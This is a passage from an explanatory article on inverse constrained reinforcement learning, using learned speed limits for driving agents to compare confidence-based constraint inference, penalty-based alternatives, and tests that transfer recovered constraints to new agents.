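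The actual method works on whole drives rather than a single number. A network estimates a probability distribution for how acceptable each drive is, and the method uses a value near the bottom of that distribution. Requesting higher confidence lowers this value and makes the constraint stricter.

On the HighD speed task, with confidence set to 70 per cent, the method had fewer violations and higher rewards than the four earlier types of method. In a separate test on a walking robot, violations and reward both fell as the researchers raised the confidence from 30 to 90 per cent. With confidence fixed at 80 per cent, the reward rose as they increased the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300. A designer who finds the policy too cautious can therefore collect more demonstrations or accept lower confidence.

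The confidence level is the chance that the inferred constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate is how often the trained policy breaks the true rule. Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 30 per cent as a sign that 70 per cent confidence works as intended, but the violation rate doesn't measure the confidence level. A policy can break a perfectly inferred limit because it brakes badly, and a policy trained on a limit that is slightly too high might break the true one on every drive. A researcher could check the confidence level directly by inferring the constraint many times from fresh sets of demonstrations and counting how often it was strict enough.

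### What the recovered constraint is

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) identified a more basic problem in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. They proved that, under idealised conditions, these methods recover the set of situations in which breaking the rule has become inevitable, which is larger than the set in which the driver has already broken it. For example, a driver avoiding a tree also avoids every combination of speed and position from which a crash is certain, so the demonstrations look the same whether the rule forbids only hitting the tree or also forbids entering those situations.

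This matters wherever a speed limit drops. If the limit falls from 30 to 22 metres per second at a sign, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs (30² − 22²)/(2 × 8) = 26 metres to slow down. The recovered constraint would therefore forbid driving at 30 metres per second within the last 26 metres before the sign, although doing so is legal.

That is useful for another car with the same brakes, because the constraint also indicates when to slow down. It would be wrong for a lorry that can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, which needs 52 metres to slow down. If the lorry started braking only 26 metres before the sign, it would pass the sign at about 26 metres per second. As Qadri and colleagues point out, a constraint learned from one vehicle can't simply be applied to a vehicle with different dynamics.

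Other recent work infers constraints on where a vehicle may go, which are easier to map than a speed limit. *DRIVE* (2025) learns from recorded traffic how likely each movement is to be acceptable. The forbidden zones it predicted were scattered across the map early in training, but closely matched the real obstacles by the 24th pass through the data. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) recovers collision-avoidance constraints for a simulated quadcopter and a swimming robot. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) is more relevant to speed limits because it tries to separate constraints that all demonstrators share from their individual preferences. For example, if a cautious driver and a hurried driver both stop accelerating at 30, a shared limit explains this better than a shared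 dislike of speed.

### Is a constraint any better than a learned penalty?

Inverse reinforcement learning, which is older and simpler than these methods, explains demonstrations by inferring only a reward. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argued in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it can also be used to infer constraints. A constrained method learns a cost c and a multiplier λ, but the policy's training uses only their product. A network that can output costs of any size can learn this product directly. The product is then subtracted from the known reward, with no need for a separate multiplier.

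Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on the five robot tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, but not on its driving tasks. Even the basic version of their method had fewer violations than MECL on most summary measures, and a version with several refinements also earned more reward. However, the results varied considerably between training runs, and the new method used SAC while MECL used PPO, which may explain some of the difference. They therefore don't claim that the simpler approach is always better.

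A follow-up, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, applied the idea to small robot cars. The known reward was for speed, and the algorithm had to infer from demonstrations that the car should stay in the right-hand lane. On the larger of two simulated tracks, the car spent nearly twice as much of its time in the correct lane as a car trained on the speed reward alone. It still left the lane more than cars trained on a hand-written reward or on a reward inferred from scratch, but those cars hardly moved. The policy made a few successful turns on a real robot.

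A penalty can work as well as a constraint on the task where it was learned, but the two can lead to different choices when the reward changes. In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, a short path earns 10 points and a longer one earns 9, yet the demonstrator always takes the longer one. A ban on the short path explains this, and so does any penalty of more than 1 point. Suppose the penalty is 1.5 points, and in a new environment the longer path earns only 8. An agent with the ban still takes the longer path, but an agent with the penalty takes the short one, which earns 8.5 after the penalty.

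The same thing would happen on the motorway if the reward per metre doubled. A recovered penalty just large enough to explain lawful driving would become too small to prevent speeding, like the fixed penalty in the earlier example. Training under a recovered constraint would raise the multiplier to compensate.

Hugessen and colleagues reply that nothing is lost, because a researcher can treat the learned penalty as a cost and find a new multiplier for the new task. That seems right, as long as the researcher remembers to do it. According to the survey, finding the multiplier still requires solving the constrained problem, so the simpler method may only postpone the work.

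Yue and colleagues compared the two approaches mathematically. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for the constrained method by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, but the bound describes a worst case, and the difference between the methods may be much smaller in real training runs. However, they also show that a transferred cost keeps the new agent safe in the critical situations that the old and new environments share, whereas a change in the reward or the dynamics can cancel out a transferred penalty.

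### Moving the constraint to a new agent

A new reward is therefore a good test of a recovered constraint. In one such test, Anwar and colleagues inferred a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of one region. They then applied it to the same robot with two legs disabled and to a simple point-like robot with a different reward. Agents trained under the inferred constraint performed as well as an expert.

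The two baselines, including the one that had matched the paper's method on the original task, produced agents that never broke the rule but earned less reward than agents trained with no constraint, because the baselines' constraints forbade too much. A recovered speed limit of 15 metres per second on a motorway would pass a test that counted only violations, so the tester should also check how much reward the new agent gives up.

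A tester could infer a speed constraint from one set of roads, double the reward per metre, and train a new agent under that constraint on roads with other posted limits. On a road with a posted limit of 22, the new agent will drive at 22 if the inferred constraint is "stay within the posted limit", but at up to 40 if it is "stay below 40".

### Using the method on a trained policy

A transfer test checks the recovered constraint, not the policy whose driving was recorded. To learn about that policy, the tester has to either include the speeding penalty in the reward given to the algorithm or leave it out, and neither choice works on ordinary training roads.

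Suppose, as before, that the policy lost 7 points for each second of speeding on a motorway where speeding gained 6. If the tester includes the penalty in the reward, lawful driving already earns the most. That explains the policy's driving without a constraint, so the algorithm finds none, even if the policy has learned the limit. If the tester leaves the penalty out, the algorithm finds a limit of 30, even if the policy only weighs the gain from speeding against the penalty.

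Recordings become informative where speeding would increase the total reward despite the penalty, as in the earlier test that cut the motorway limit to 22. A policy that still drives at 22 there gives up 7 points per second under its full training reward, so the algorithm now needs a constraint to explain its driving. When the constraint is a single number, like a speed limit, the tester can see it from the car's speed alone. The algorithm would be more useful for a rule with several conditions, such as a speed that depends on the limit, the weather and the distance to the car in front, because a tester might not guess its form in advance.
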